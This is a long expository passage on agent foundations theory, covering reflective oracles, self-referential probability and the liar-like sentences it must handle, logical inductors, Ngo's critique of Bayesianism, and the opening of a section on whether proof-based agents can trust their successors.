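A quantity is "limit-computable", the term in the title of the 2024 paper, if some program produces a series of guesses that converges on the right answer. The program need not ever indicate how close it has come, so the property is less practical than its name suggests. For example, to guess whether a given program will ever halt, one can run it and answer "no" until it halts, then switch to "yes". This procedure changes its answer at most once and is eventually right, but someone who has watched it answer "no" for a year cannot tell whether that answer is final.

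The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no method for finding one. Leike and colleagues later showed that a search can produce a limit-computable one. The search puts all possible questions in a fixed order. At stage $k$, it considers tables of answers to the first $k$ questions, where each entry is the probability of answering yes, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks whether the results so far are consistent with the table obeying the oracle's rules. If they are, it extends the table to the next question with finer rounding. If no extension works, it backs up and tries another table. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search can back up to it only finitely often, and the early entries eventually stop changing, though there is no way to know when they have. The number of tables also grows very quickly, with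 about $10^{30}$ for the first ten questions.

With this oracle, the Thompson-sampling strategies are limit-computable as well. Wyeth and colleagues can therefore state their main result without mentioning oracles: there are limit-computable strategies that approach equilibrium in every computable game. This improves on AIXI, which is not limit-computable unless one settles for approximately optimal actions. But an agent has to act at some definite time, and if its strategy only converges, it can't determine whether its current guess is any good.

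These agents are embedded only in the sense that they can reason about a world that contains them and their equals. They do not have to reason with less computation than that world uses, as a machine with fixed memory and a deadline must. Wyeth, who works enthusiastically on the theory, no longer believes that it can directly address limited computation, and warns of a "theory of nothing", since every agent inside a computationally limited universe has limits of its own. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another, which makes each prediction with a fixed amount of work and so avoids an infinite regress. Such a network lacks the theory's guarantees, and nobody yet knows how to train one that reliably approximates Bayesian prediction from a prior that favours simple worlds.

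## Probabilities for statements about one's own probabilities

When a program asks a reflective oracle about the program's own output, the oracle's only consistent answer may be a coin toss. A similar problem arises when an agent has credences about its own credences. Let G be the sentence "My credence in G is below 1/2." A coherent agent that knows its own credences exactly cannot assign any credence to G. In 2013, four researchers proved that a coherent agent can assign a credence to G if its knowledge of its own credences is allowed an infinitesimal error, meaning one smaller than any positive fraction. No computer could calculate the credences they described.

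### A sentence with no coherent credence

Here, an agent has exact self-knowledge if it is always certain whether its credence in a claim reaches a given number. Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) gives a short proof that no coherent agent can have it. Suppose a coherent agent does, and let G be the claim that the agent's credence in G is below 1/2. If its credence in G is 1/2 or more, it is certain of that, and so certain that G is false. Its credence in G must then be 0, which is a contradiction. If its credence in G is below 1/2, it is certain of that, and so certain of G. Its credence in G must then be 1, which is also a contradiction, and there are no other cases.

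The proof uses only two rules of probability. The agent must give equivalent sentences the same credence, and if it is certain of a claim, it must give the claim's negation a credence of 0.

Ordinary situations can have the same structure as G. Campbell-Moore adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which Alice hopes for a promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if her credence that she will get the job is below 1/2, and she cannot hide her confidence. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in Alice's position should refuse to believe that her prospects depend on her credence in this way.

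That reply doesn't work for G, because arithmetic guarantees that such a sentence exists. Logicians can give every sentence of a formal language a code number, so that a formula about numbers is indirectly about sentences. The diagonal lemma shows that for any property the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. If an agent's language includes arithmetic and can express "my credence in sentence number n is below 1/2", the language contains a version of G, whether or not the designer wanted one.

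### Introspective robots

AI researchers met this problem earlier, in systems without credences. In logic-based AI, an agent stores its beliefs as a list of sentences, called its knowledge base, and reasons by proving further sentences from them. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) describes a robot that knows the positions of a black, a dotted and a white block. Somebody adds a striped block and tells the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but first it must notice that its knowledge base contains nothing about it.

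A designer could avoid sentences like G by letting the robot put "I know that" in front of a sentence but giving it no way to talk about sentences in general. The robot could then say that it doesn't know that the striped block is on the white one, but not "Nothing I know is about a striped block" or "Some of my beliefs are false", because these generalize over everything it knows or believes. Bolander therefore treats knowledge as a property of sentences, so the diagonal lemma applies.

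The result is the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Let S be "The robot does not know S." If the robot knew S, then S would be true, since nobody can know a falsehood, and so the robot would not know S. Therefore the robot does not know S, which is exactly what S states. But the robot can follow this proof, so it also knows S, and that is a contradiction. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so this one sentence would let the robot prove anything, including both that the black block is on the floor and that it isn't.

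Bolander's remedy begins with a map of which sentences refer to which. For example, an arrow goes from "I know that the black block is on the floor" to "The black block is on the floor". A sentence refers to itself if a chain of arrows leads from it back to itself. Bolander used the properties of these maps to construct several theories that allow a good deal of introspection, and proved them consistent.

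Replacing knowledge with credence doesn't remove the paradox. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that an agent with credence 1 in a claim also has credence 1 that its credence in the claim is 1. Applying this principle to the sentence "My credence in this sentence is not 1" leads to the same contradiction by nearly the same steps. However, the argument requires the agent to be certain of the principle, and an agent might obey it in every case without being certain that it does.

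### The loophole in Tarski's theorem

All these sentences are variants of the liar, "This sentence is not true." Alfred Tarski used the liar in the 1930s to prove that a language rich enough to express arithmetic cannot define its own truth predicate. Such a predicate would make "'A' is true" equivalent to A for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma would then supply a liar sentence L, and the equivalence for L would be the contradiction "L if and only if not L".

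Tarski's solution was a hierarchy of languages, each of which can express truth only for the languages below it. In 1975, Saul Kripke developed another approach, which leaves some sentences neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that when self-reference matters, this leaves many useful sentences undefined along with the paradoxical ones. In that paper, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google asked whether a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate could at least contain its own probability function.

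Here $P(A)$ is the agent's actual credence in A, and $P('A')$ is the expression in the agent's own language that is meant to refer to that credence. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* starts with the rule that, for any fractions $a$ and $b$, $a < P(A) < b$ if and only if the agent is certain that $a < P('A') < b$. The rule fails for the sentence F, "My credence in F is below 1." Under the rule, the agent's credence in F would be below 1 if and only if the agent were certain of F, which would make that credence 1.

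Christiano and colleagues kept only one direction of the rule. For every sentence A and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$a < P(A) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P('A') < b\big) = 1$$

An agent with credence 0.64 in some claim is therefore certain that this credence is between 0.63 and 0.65, between 0.6399 and 0.6401, and so on for smaller and smaller intervals around 0.64. But the rule never makes the agent certain that the credence is exactly 0.64.

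This is enough to rescue G. If the agent's credence in G were above 1/2, the agent would be certain of that and so certain that G was false. If it were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of G. But suppose it is exactly 1/2. Any open interval around 1/2 contains numbers on both sides, so the rule leaves open whether the credence is below 1/2. The agent can be 50% confident that it is and 50% confident that it isn't, and since "it is below 1/2" is just what G means, its credence in G is 1/2, as we supposed. (G is in fact false, because 1/2 is not below 1/2, but the agent can't tell.)

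The agent can think its credence in G might be below 1/2 while being certain that it differs from 1/2 by less than every positive fraction. This is possible because coherent credences behave like a weighted average over all the models of the agent's theory, which are the possible worlds that its axioms allow. Some of those models contain infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. In models with half the total weight, the agent's credence in G can be infinitesimally below 1/2.

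### Why such credences exist

The argument about G covers only one sentence, but Christiano and colleagues needed a single assignment of credences that obeys the rule for all sentences at once. The description of a coherent assignment $Q$ consists of every correct statement that the credence in some sentence lies strictly between two fractions. Let $f(Q)$ be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of everything in that description. If $Q$ belongs to $f(Q)$, it is certain of its own description and therefore obeys the rule.

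For G alone, a graph can plot $Q$'s credence in G on the horizontal axis and the credences in G that $f(Q)$ allows on the vertical axis. To the left of 1/2 the only allowed credence is 1, and to the right it is 0. At 1/2, every credence from 0 to 1 is allowed, so a vertical line joins the two levels. An assignment that belongs to its own set lies on the diagonal, where the two credences are equal, and the diagonal crosses the vertical line at 1/2. Exact self-knowledge would remove the vertical line, so the diagonal would no longer meet any allowed credence.

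Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to infinitely many sentences. It requires $f(Q)$ to be nonempty and to contain every mixture of its members, and the graph to have no gaps of the kind just described. The set is never empty because one can always read the symbol $P$ as referring to $Q$. The open intervals prevent the gaps because if $Q$'s credence in a sentence is strictly between $a$ and $b$, so is the credence of every assignment close enough to $Q$. If the description of $Q$ used exact values instead, a tiny change in $Q$ could make it false.

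### What the construction costs

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no way to compute it, and in this case no program can. The credences are coherent, so the agent is logically omniscient, and *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that no computable assignment can achieve this. Suppose a program could calculate coherent credences for a theory that includes arithmetic. We could use it to go through all sentences in order, adding either the sentence or its negation to a list, always choosing one with credence above 1/3 given the list so far. One of the two always has credence at least 1/2, so the search succeeds. The list would then be a consistent theory, generated by a program, that settles every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

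The sentence F, "my credence in F is below 1", causes a stranger problem. If the agent's credence in F were below 1, the rule would make it certain of that, and so certain of F. Its credence in F must therefore be 1, which makes F false, so the agent is certain of something false about itself. The rule also makes it certain, for every positive whole number $n$, that its credence in F is above $1 - 1/n$. Being certain of F, the agent is certain that its credence falls short of 1 by at least $1/n$ for some $n$, but it gives credence 0 to this for each particular $n$. This violates the Gaifman condition, that the credence in "some number has this property" should be the limit, as $n$ grows, of the credences in "one of the numbers up to $n$ has it". Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, credits Hannes Leitgeb with noticing the problem.

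A designer who gave up the rule to keep the Gaifman condition would have an agent that is even further from computable. An agent that is certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic and satisfies the condition must be certain of every arithmetical truth. If a formula of arithmetic could define its credences, "has credence 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem this way to show that such probabilities are not definable in arithmetic. They are therefore not even limit-computable, whereas the strategies built on reflective oracles are.

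Christiano's agent also cannot be certain that it obeys the rule. If it were, it could reason that its credence in F is below 1, so by the rule it must be certain of this, which makes it certain of F and means its credence in F is 1. It has to obey the rule without fully believing that it does, much like an agent under the 2022 axioms. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a weaker rule could be both true of an agent and known to it.

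### Is coherence still rational?

In 2013 Michael Caie drew the more radical conclusion that an agent facing a sentence like G may be rationally required to be incoherent. Joyce's accuracy argument compares credences across every possible case, including cases that could not arise if the agent had those credences. Caie thought the agent should count only its accuracy in the world that would result from adopting them. Suppose inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between credences and truth values. If the agent has credence 1/2 in G and credence 1 in its negation, G is false and the agent's inaccuracy is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. This incoherent pair is more accurate than the best coherent pair, 1/2 and 1/2, which has an inaccuracy of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

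Betting arguments don't justify coherence here either. If an agent's credence in G is 0.5, G is false, and a bookmaker who knows this can sell the agent a ticket that pays a dollar if G is true for 50 cents and keep the money. If the agent's credence is 0.4, G is true, and the bookmaker can buy the ticket from the agent for 40 cents and collect a dollar. Campbell-Moore shows that a bookmaker can exploit any credences in such a case, coherent or not. The theorem that coherent agents can't be exploited this way assumes that a bet's result doesn't depend on the agent's credence, and here it does. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent should not use its credence in G as a betting price.

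Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's standard for good reasons. The standard can also require negative credences and different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and its requirements change with the measure of inaccuracy. It even requires some agents to be wrong about their own credences, although Caie had objected to coherence because it conflicts with introspection. Campbell-Moore suggests that an agent should instead use its current credences to estimate how accurate other possible credences would be.

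Campbell-Moore's own proposal adapts Kripke's theory of truth. It evaluates sentences in stages, starting with those that don't mention truth or probability. Suppose an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls, and an agent learns only that the drawn ball isn't yellow. The first stage settles, for each possible draw, whether the ball is blue. The next stage settles that the agent's credence in blue is 1/2, and a later stage settles that the agent is certain of having that credence. No stage settles G, because evaluating G requires a value for G, so G gets the whole range from 0 to 1 instead of a single number.

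In this theory, introspection is consistent when stated with a truth predicate: if it is true that the agent's credence in A is at least $x$, then the agent is certain that it is. A suitable version of the Gaifman condition can hold too. But the logical truth "G or not G" also gets the range from 0 to 1, so the agent is no longer coherent in the ordinary sense. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) reaches the related view that a rational agent should suspend judgment on such sentences. Both positions are reasonable for a philosopher who only has to say what to believe, but an agent that has to act on G, as Alice might when deciding whether to sign an expensive lease, would need a further rule for choosing without a single credence.

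### Self-knowledge with a margin of error

The 2013 rule appeals to designers because it treats all sentences alike. They don't have to identify which ones refer to themselves, and G gets an ordinary number. The loss of precision hardly matters in practice. The warehouse robot with credence 0.64 in a faulty sensor can be certain that this credence is above 0.5, and a plan that depends on its confidence rarely needs more precision than that. Programmers already avoid checking whether two calculated decimals are exactly equal. Christiano and colleagues even suggested that Tarski's result is, in a way, a by-product of insisting on complete certainty, without allowing even an infinitesimal error.

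Nobody can build their agent because its credences are uncomputable, but approximate self-knowledge doesn't require uncomputable credences. Logical inductors are computable, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the probabilities they assign to a series of sentences like G converge on 1/2. A designer can therefore ask for an agent that monitors its own confidence to within a margin of error as small as the task requires, though no coherent agent can do so with no margin at all. Whether approximate self-knowledge also helps with Löb's theorem and trust in successors is a separate question.

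## Logical induction: probabilities for claims not yet proved

Logical inductors can monitor their own credences to within a shrinking margin of error, but their inventors' more basic aim was to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone proves or refutes them. A standard Bayesian agent can't do this, because coherence requires it to be certain of every theorem already. In 2016 five MIRI researchers replaced coherence with a weaker requirement that a program can meet, and derived many attractive properties from it. The program is far too slow to use, and there is no limit on how long its guarantees may take to hold.

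### Why logical omniscience is a design problem

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would naturally pick a credence of 0.1, but a coherent agent that accepts the axioms of arithmetic must have credence 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose an agent can pay 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is a 7, and calculating the digit would use 2 cents of electricity. If the agent's credence in a 7 is 0.1, buying the ticket without calculating has an expected value of −10 cents. Calculating first, and buying only if the digit is a 7, has an expected value of 0.1 × 80 − 2 = 6 cents, so the agent should calculate. A logically omniscient agent never has a reason to calculate, so a theory that assumes omniscience can't help a real machine decide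 how long to compute. A designer can't build the omniscient agent either, because no program can compute coherent credences for all of arithmetic.

The betting argument for coherence has a related flaw. If the digit is not a 7, a bookmaker who has calculated it can sell the agent a ticket for 10 cents and be certain to keep the money. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* points out, a bookmaker can do this by knowing a single logical fact that the agent doesn't, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every Dutch book. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had called for a weaker test. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one by limiting how much the bookmakers can compute and disregarding any profit that stays below some fixed amount.

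### The logical induction criterion

The agent's credences serve as prices in a market. On each day $n$, the agent sets a price $P_n(\varphi)$, between 0 and 1 dollar, for every sentence $\varphi$ of a formal language, and it must buy or sell shares at that price. A share in $\varphi$ is worth a dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences, which on day $n$ is called $D_n$. For example, $D_n$ might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

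A trader is a program that places orders each day after seeing the prices. The number of shares it orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. The trader must also be efficient, meaning the time it takes to compute its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$.

Some sentences will never be proved or refuted, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world on day $n$ is a way of labelling all sentences true or false that makes everything in $D_n$ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. It may contain deeper contradictions that the theorem prover hasn't found yet. If $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, and $W(\cdot)$ is the value of a set of holdings in world $W$, then the trader exploits the market if the set

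$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and its possible gains grow without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover reaches the sentence on day 10, the trader never has more than $4.50 at risk and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so it exploits the market. If the price of the claim about the digit of π falls to 0 once the theorem prover reaches that digit, the bookmaker who knows the digit can make only a limited total profit and so does not exploit the market.

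Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B has a proof. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once the theorem prover lists "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### How the algorithm sets prices

To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues first list every efficient trader. They pair every program with every polynomial time limit, and treat a program that exceeds its limit as placing no order. On day $n$ the algorithm uses the first $n$ traders on the list.

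The algorithm then caps each trader's losses. It makes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with a budget of $2, and so on. A copy places the same orders as the original, but scales down any order that could take its losses past its budget in some plausible world. It stops trading for good once the original could have lost that much. The algorithm combines all the copies into one "trading firm", in which the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and so could the firm, because an unlimited gain is still unlimited when multiplied by a small fixed weight.

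The remaining task is to find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing, even though its orders depend on those prices. A rule can raise each price by the number of shares the firm buys, or lower it by the number it sells, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade in a sentence, buys it for a dollar, or sells it for nothing, and it can't profit from any of these.

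For example, suppose the price of a sentence is $p$, trader 1 orders $0.9 - p$ shares and trader 2 orders $0.3 - p$, where a negative order is a sale. If no budget limits them, their copies have total weights of 1/2 and 1/4. At a price of 0.7, trader 1's copies buy a total of 0.1 shares and trader 2's copies sell a total of 0.1, so the firm does not trade. This price is a weighted average of the two traders' estimates, 0.9 and 0.3.

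A computer can find such prices only approximately. The algorithm searches until it finds prices at which the firm can gain no more than $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world. Over all days these gains add up to at most a dollar, so the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

### What the prices come to reflect

Most of the properties are proved by showing that if the property failed, an efficient trader could exploit the failure. For instance, the price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, because otherwise a trader could make a Dutch book against the market every day. The inductor therefore approaches logical omniscience but never reaches it.

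A logical inductor can recognize patterns before the proofs arrive. This is harder than giving theorems the right credence eventually, which a program could do by pricing every sentence at 0 until a proof appears and then moving it to 1. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and each run takes far longer than the last. The only way to check a particular case may be to run the program. A logical inductor's price on day $n$ for "on input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however long the runs take. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the run to finish, collect a dollar and repeat. The sum of the separate prices for the three outputs also approaches 1, even while nobody can tell which output is correct.

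Distant digits of π lack such a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that calculating the digits directly soon becomes hopeless. If no efficient method can pick out positions where 7s are unusually common or rare, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. That price corresponds to a credence of 10 percent, which seemed sensible at the start but which a coherent agent can't have.

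Logical inductors are also well calibrated, in the sense that if the price is about 0.8 for infinitely many sentences in a series, then about 80% of those sentences are true, provided the proportion converges. It may not converge. Suppose the first sentence depends on one distant digit of π, the next ten all depend on a second, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A price of 0.5 for each sentence is sensible, but after a long block of true sentences, well over half of the sentences so far will be true. The theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning to near 50%.

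An inductor's credence in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute never settles at 0 or 1. Such sentences can represent observations, like a sensor's readings, and in the limit the inductor gives any finite series of them at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior would. It can therefore learn from experience as well as from proofs. It also changes its credences just by computing for longer, which conditionalization doesn't allow. Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* explains the lessons of logical induction through the philosophy of Richard Jeffrey, who had already argued that rational changes of belief need not follow Bayes' rule.

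### An inductor's beliefs about itself

Because the formal language can describe computer programs, it can also describe the inductor. Suppose that on each day $n$ the price of the $n$th sentence in some series is 0.75. The price of "today's price for the $n$th sentence is above 0.7" then approaches 1. The inductor may misjudge whether a price very close to 0.7 is above it, but only within a margin that shrinks towards zero. The agent that Christiano and colleagues described in 2013 had more precise beliefs about its own credences, but no program could compute those credences.

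The sentence "The price of this sentence on day $n$ will be below 80 cents" resembles the liar. If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and traders want to buy it. If the price is higher, the sentence is false and they want to sell. Because traders' orders vary continuously with the price, they balance at some price in between, and this price approaches 80 cents as $n$ grows. In a long series of such sentences, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a high-precision brain scanner who asks how confident you are that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will be less than 80% confident of this same claim. Any firm opinion undermines itself, so your confidence ends up very close to 80%.

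An inductor also comes to trust the axioms it reasons from. If the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, then for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day $n$ that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than $f(n)$ symbols approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The claim that no contradiction exists at all is one of those whose probability never settles at 0 or 1, because consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem).

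The self-trust theorem is about the inductor's future credences. Roughly, it says that

$$E_{now}\big(\varphi \mid P_{later}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

where $E_{now}$ is an expected value according to today's prices, $\varphi$ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the curly sign allows an error that vanishes in the long run. If an inductor doubts a claim today but supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of it, then on that supposition its credence is already at least about 95%. This is close to van Fraassen's reflection principle, with the difference that the later credence may come from further thought alone. Researchers have since used inductors to model trust between people and AI systems.

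The rough version is false for some sentences. Let $\varphi$ be "My credence in this sentence on day 100 will be below 1/2." On the supposition that the credence will be 1/2 or more, $\varphi$ is certainly false, and today's credence in it should be 0. An agent that trusted its later self here would be making a mistake. The actual theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1:

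$$\text{weight} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } P_{later}(\varphi) \le p \\ \big(P_{later}(\varphi) - p\big)/\delta & \text{if } p < P_{later}(\varphi) \le p + \delta \\ 1 & \text{if } P_{later}(\varphi) > p + \delta \end{cases}$$

By the theorem, the expected value of $\varphi$ times this weight is at least about $p$ times the expected weight. Suppose the day in question is late enough for the inductor to have learned how such sentences work, so that its later credence in $\varphi$ will be extremely close to 1/2. With $p = 0.48$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the weight is 1 whether that credence ends up just above or just below 1/2. Today's credence in $\varphi$ is about 0.5, which is more than 0.48, as the theorem requires. With $p = 0.5$, the weight is almost 0 in either case, so the theorem requires almost nothing. The soft threshold prevents the inductor from conditioning on which side of 1/2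 its later credence will fall, the one fact that would make it distrust its later self.

### Guarantees without deadlines

All of these properties hold in the long run, and the criterion doesn't restrict prices over any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if somebody changes its prices on day 23, for example by setting them all to 0. The same is true if somebody changes its prices on each of the first billion days. So no finite record could establish whether a system meets the criterion.

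A better algorithm would not provide a deadline either. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and margin of error, a day after which the price is sure to be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for any day after the deadline when the price is still too low. The first search succeeds if the sentence is a theorem, and the second succeeds if it isn't, because the price then converges to something below 1. But no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

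The published algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. It tries one list of prices after another, and for each it checks every way of labelling the sentences in the day's orders true or false. With only 100 sentences, there are about $10^{30}$ labellings. The algorithm also can't focus on the questions that matter for a decision, so it couldn't help the agent decide whether to calculate a digit of π.

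Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge all this and compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run either. They note that its basic method, consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones, is common in machine learning, and they hope logical induction will be similarly useful. The hope is reasonable but rests on an analogy. Until someone derives a practical method from the theory, designers can use it mainly as a source of tests. They can check over a limited period whether a system's credences in exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to 1, or whether it is calibrated on questions it hasn't had time to work out, though the theorems put no limit on how long a good system might take to pass.

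### Ngo's objection to true-or-false hypotheses

Logical induction still assigns credences to sentences that are either true or false. Richard Ngo thinks Bayesian epistemology goes wrong by doing this. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo discusses Blockhead, an imaginary machine that answers every input correctly without doing anything like thinking. The example shows that an "idealized version" of a process may be a different kind of thing from the process itself. Ngo suspects this is true of Solomonoff induction, which considers every way the universe could be and never has to invent a theory.

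Ngo (2024), in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, argues that truth comes in degrees and that people should evaluate whole models of the world instead of separate propositions. Most models are hard to translate into propositions. A neural network may contain a great deal of knowledge, but a single internal weight of 0.3 is not a claim about the world. Even simple models are hard to judge one proposition at a time. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which sounds absurd because it rules out mountains. It makes more sense to say that the spherical model as a whole is closer to the truth than a flat one, and that it is good for astronomy and useless for choosing a ski resort.

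Bayesians measure evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half the possibilities. This works for guessing a stranger's name. But Ngo argues that if every physicist with a doctorate had contributed a single bit towards unifying quantum theory and general relativity, they would have finished long ago. Most of their work goes into constructing theories, and Bayesianism offers almost no guidance on that. Ngo would keep it for the special case where somebody has already listed all the hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true.

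John Wentworth replied that degrees of truth are a step in the wrong direction. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away, he argued, it is more useful to ask how many metres off the figure might be than to ask how true it is. If a word has several meanings, a Bayesian can treat the intended meaning as another unknown. Ngo answered that there may be no intended meaning to discover. A friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years may never have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count as human. Wentworth accepted that some uncertainty about meaning could remain even after one knew every physical fact, but saw no reason why probabilities couldn't represent it.

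Wentworth's approach can handle the claim that the Earth is a sphere. If "sphere" means "roughly a sphere", the claim is true, but it doesn't imply that all points on the surface are equally far from the centre. If it means "exactly a sphere", the claim does imply this, but it is false. A Bayesian who is unsure of the meaning can therefore give the claim a high credence and the claim about distances a very low one. Self-reference is a better case for degrees of truth, and Wentworth and Demski agreed that it requires something like them. Demski described a logic in which truth values run from 0 to 1 and every predicate of truth must be continuous. The same restriction lets a logical inductor's market find a price for the liar sentence. But Wentworth's reply does not address Ngo's point about constructing theories, and Wentworth conceded that Bayesianism by itself gives little guidance on how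 to build good models.

### Traders as scientific theories

By 2026 Ngo had come to see logical induction as a major step towards a formal account of science, with traders corresponding to theories. At any given time, most traders, like most theories, are not yet under consideration. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas a trader can trade on only one subject. Traders also aren't mutually exclusive, so a good reasoner can rely on many of them at once. On this reading, a trader's wealth, which it earns by being right when the market is wrong, is something like its degree of truth.

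Ngo pointed out several gaps in the comparison. A trader earns money only on bets it makes after joining the market, so it would get no credit for explaining facts that everyone already knew, such as Mercury's orbit, which general relativity explained. Solomonoff induction treats old and new evidence alike, because its prior already penalizes a hypothesis for any extra information added to fit old data. Scientists fall in between, giving some credit for explaining old facts but more for successful predictions, because it is hard to tell how far a theory has been tailored to the facts it explains. One reply to Ngo is that scientists are therefore approximating Solomonoff induction but are bad at measuring simplicity, so Solomonoff induction can remain the ideal.

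Traders also can't pass on their reputation. When physicists correct one mistaken part of a theory, the new version keeps most of the credit for the old one's successes, but a modified trader gets no credit for the original's. Ngo suggested letting traders invest in one another. Some traders also make money without modelling the world. For example, a program can profit by buying "A or B" whenever it is cheaper than A alone, without estimating whether A or B is true.

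A trader's wealth is a doubtful measure of how true its theory is, because traders compete for wealth. If a trader with a mostly true theory split its money among a hundred traders with slight variations of that theory, each would be poor even though its theory was still mostly true. A trader that bets against the consensus can also become richer than one that agrees with it and is right more often.

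A more technical objection is that "wealth" has little meaning in the published algorithm. A trader's initial weight depends on its place in the list, and the proof works for any computable list that includes all the efficient traders. Possible losses do reduce a trader's influence. If a trader could at some point have lost $10, its ten copies with the smallest budgets have stopped trading, and the rest have about a thousandth of its original weight. But a trader that made the same bets at a tenth of the size would have kept half of its weight. A copy can also stop because of a loss in a world that later proofs rule out, so a trader that bets heavily on true claims with very long proofs may lose most of its weight before those claims are proved. The algorithm also never discards a trader, since copies with larger budgets always remain and it must run them every day. Wealth is much closer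 to what Ngo had in mind in a related design, the bounded rational inductive agent, where hypotheses bid for the right to make decisions and drop out of the auction when they run out of money.

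## Whether an agent can endorse its successor

An agent that can rewrite its own program, or build a machine to take over its work, has to decide whether to trust something it can't predict in detail. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that if an agent acts only when it can prove an action safe, it can't approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms. Agents that maximize expected utility can avoid this obstacle, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that under certain assumptions such agents have no motive to rewrite themselves. But the paper's most informative theorem assumes that the agent knows how good its future choices will be before it knows what they are.

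### A program that acts only on proof

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to change the other, given the chance. A design tiles if agents built with it trust their later versions and their successors in this sense, so that the design repeats over time as tiles repeat across a floor.

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a toy version of the problem. Somebody asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. The designer wants the program and every later program in the chain to take the chocolate, but also wants the program to accept a wide range of successors.

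A program is "good" if every chain of successors that starts with it consists entirely of programs that take the chocolate. The natural design is a program that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor whenever it can prove that the successor is good. The proof has to rely on general features of the successor, such as "it never accepts anything without a proof", a requirement called Vingean reflection. The program can't work out everything the successor will do, because a successor worth building will find solutions that the program would have missed.

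One test is whether the program accepts an exact copy of itself. Let T be the axioms from which it reasons. The program can prove, by reading the code, that the copy accepts only programs that T proves to be good. To conclude that those programs are good, it also needs to know that whatever T proves is true.

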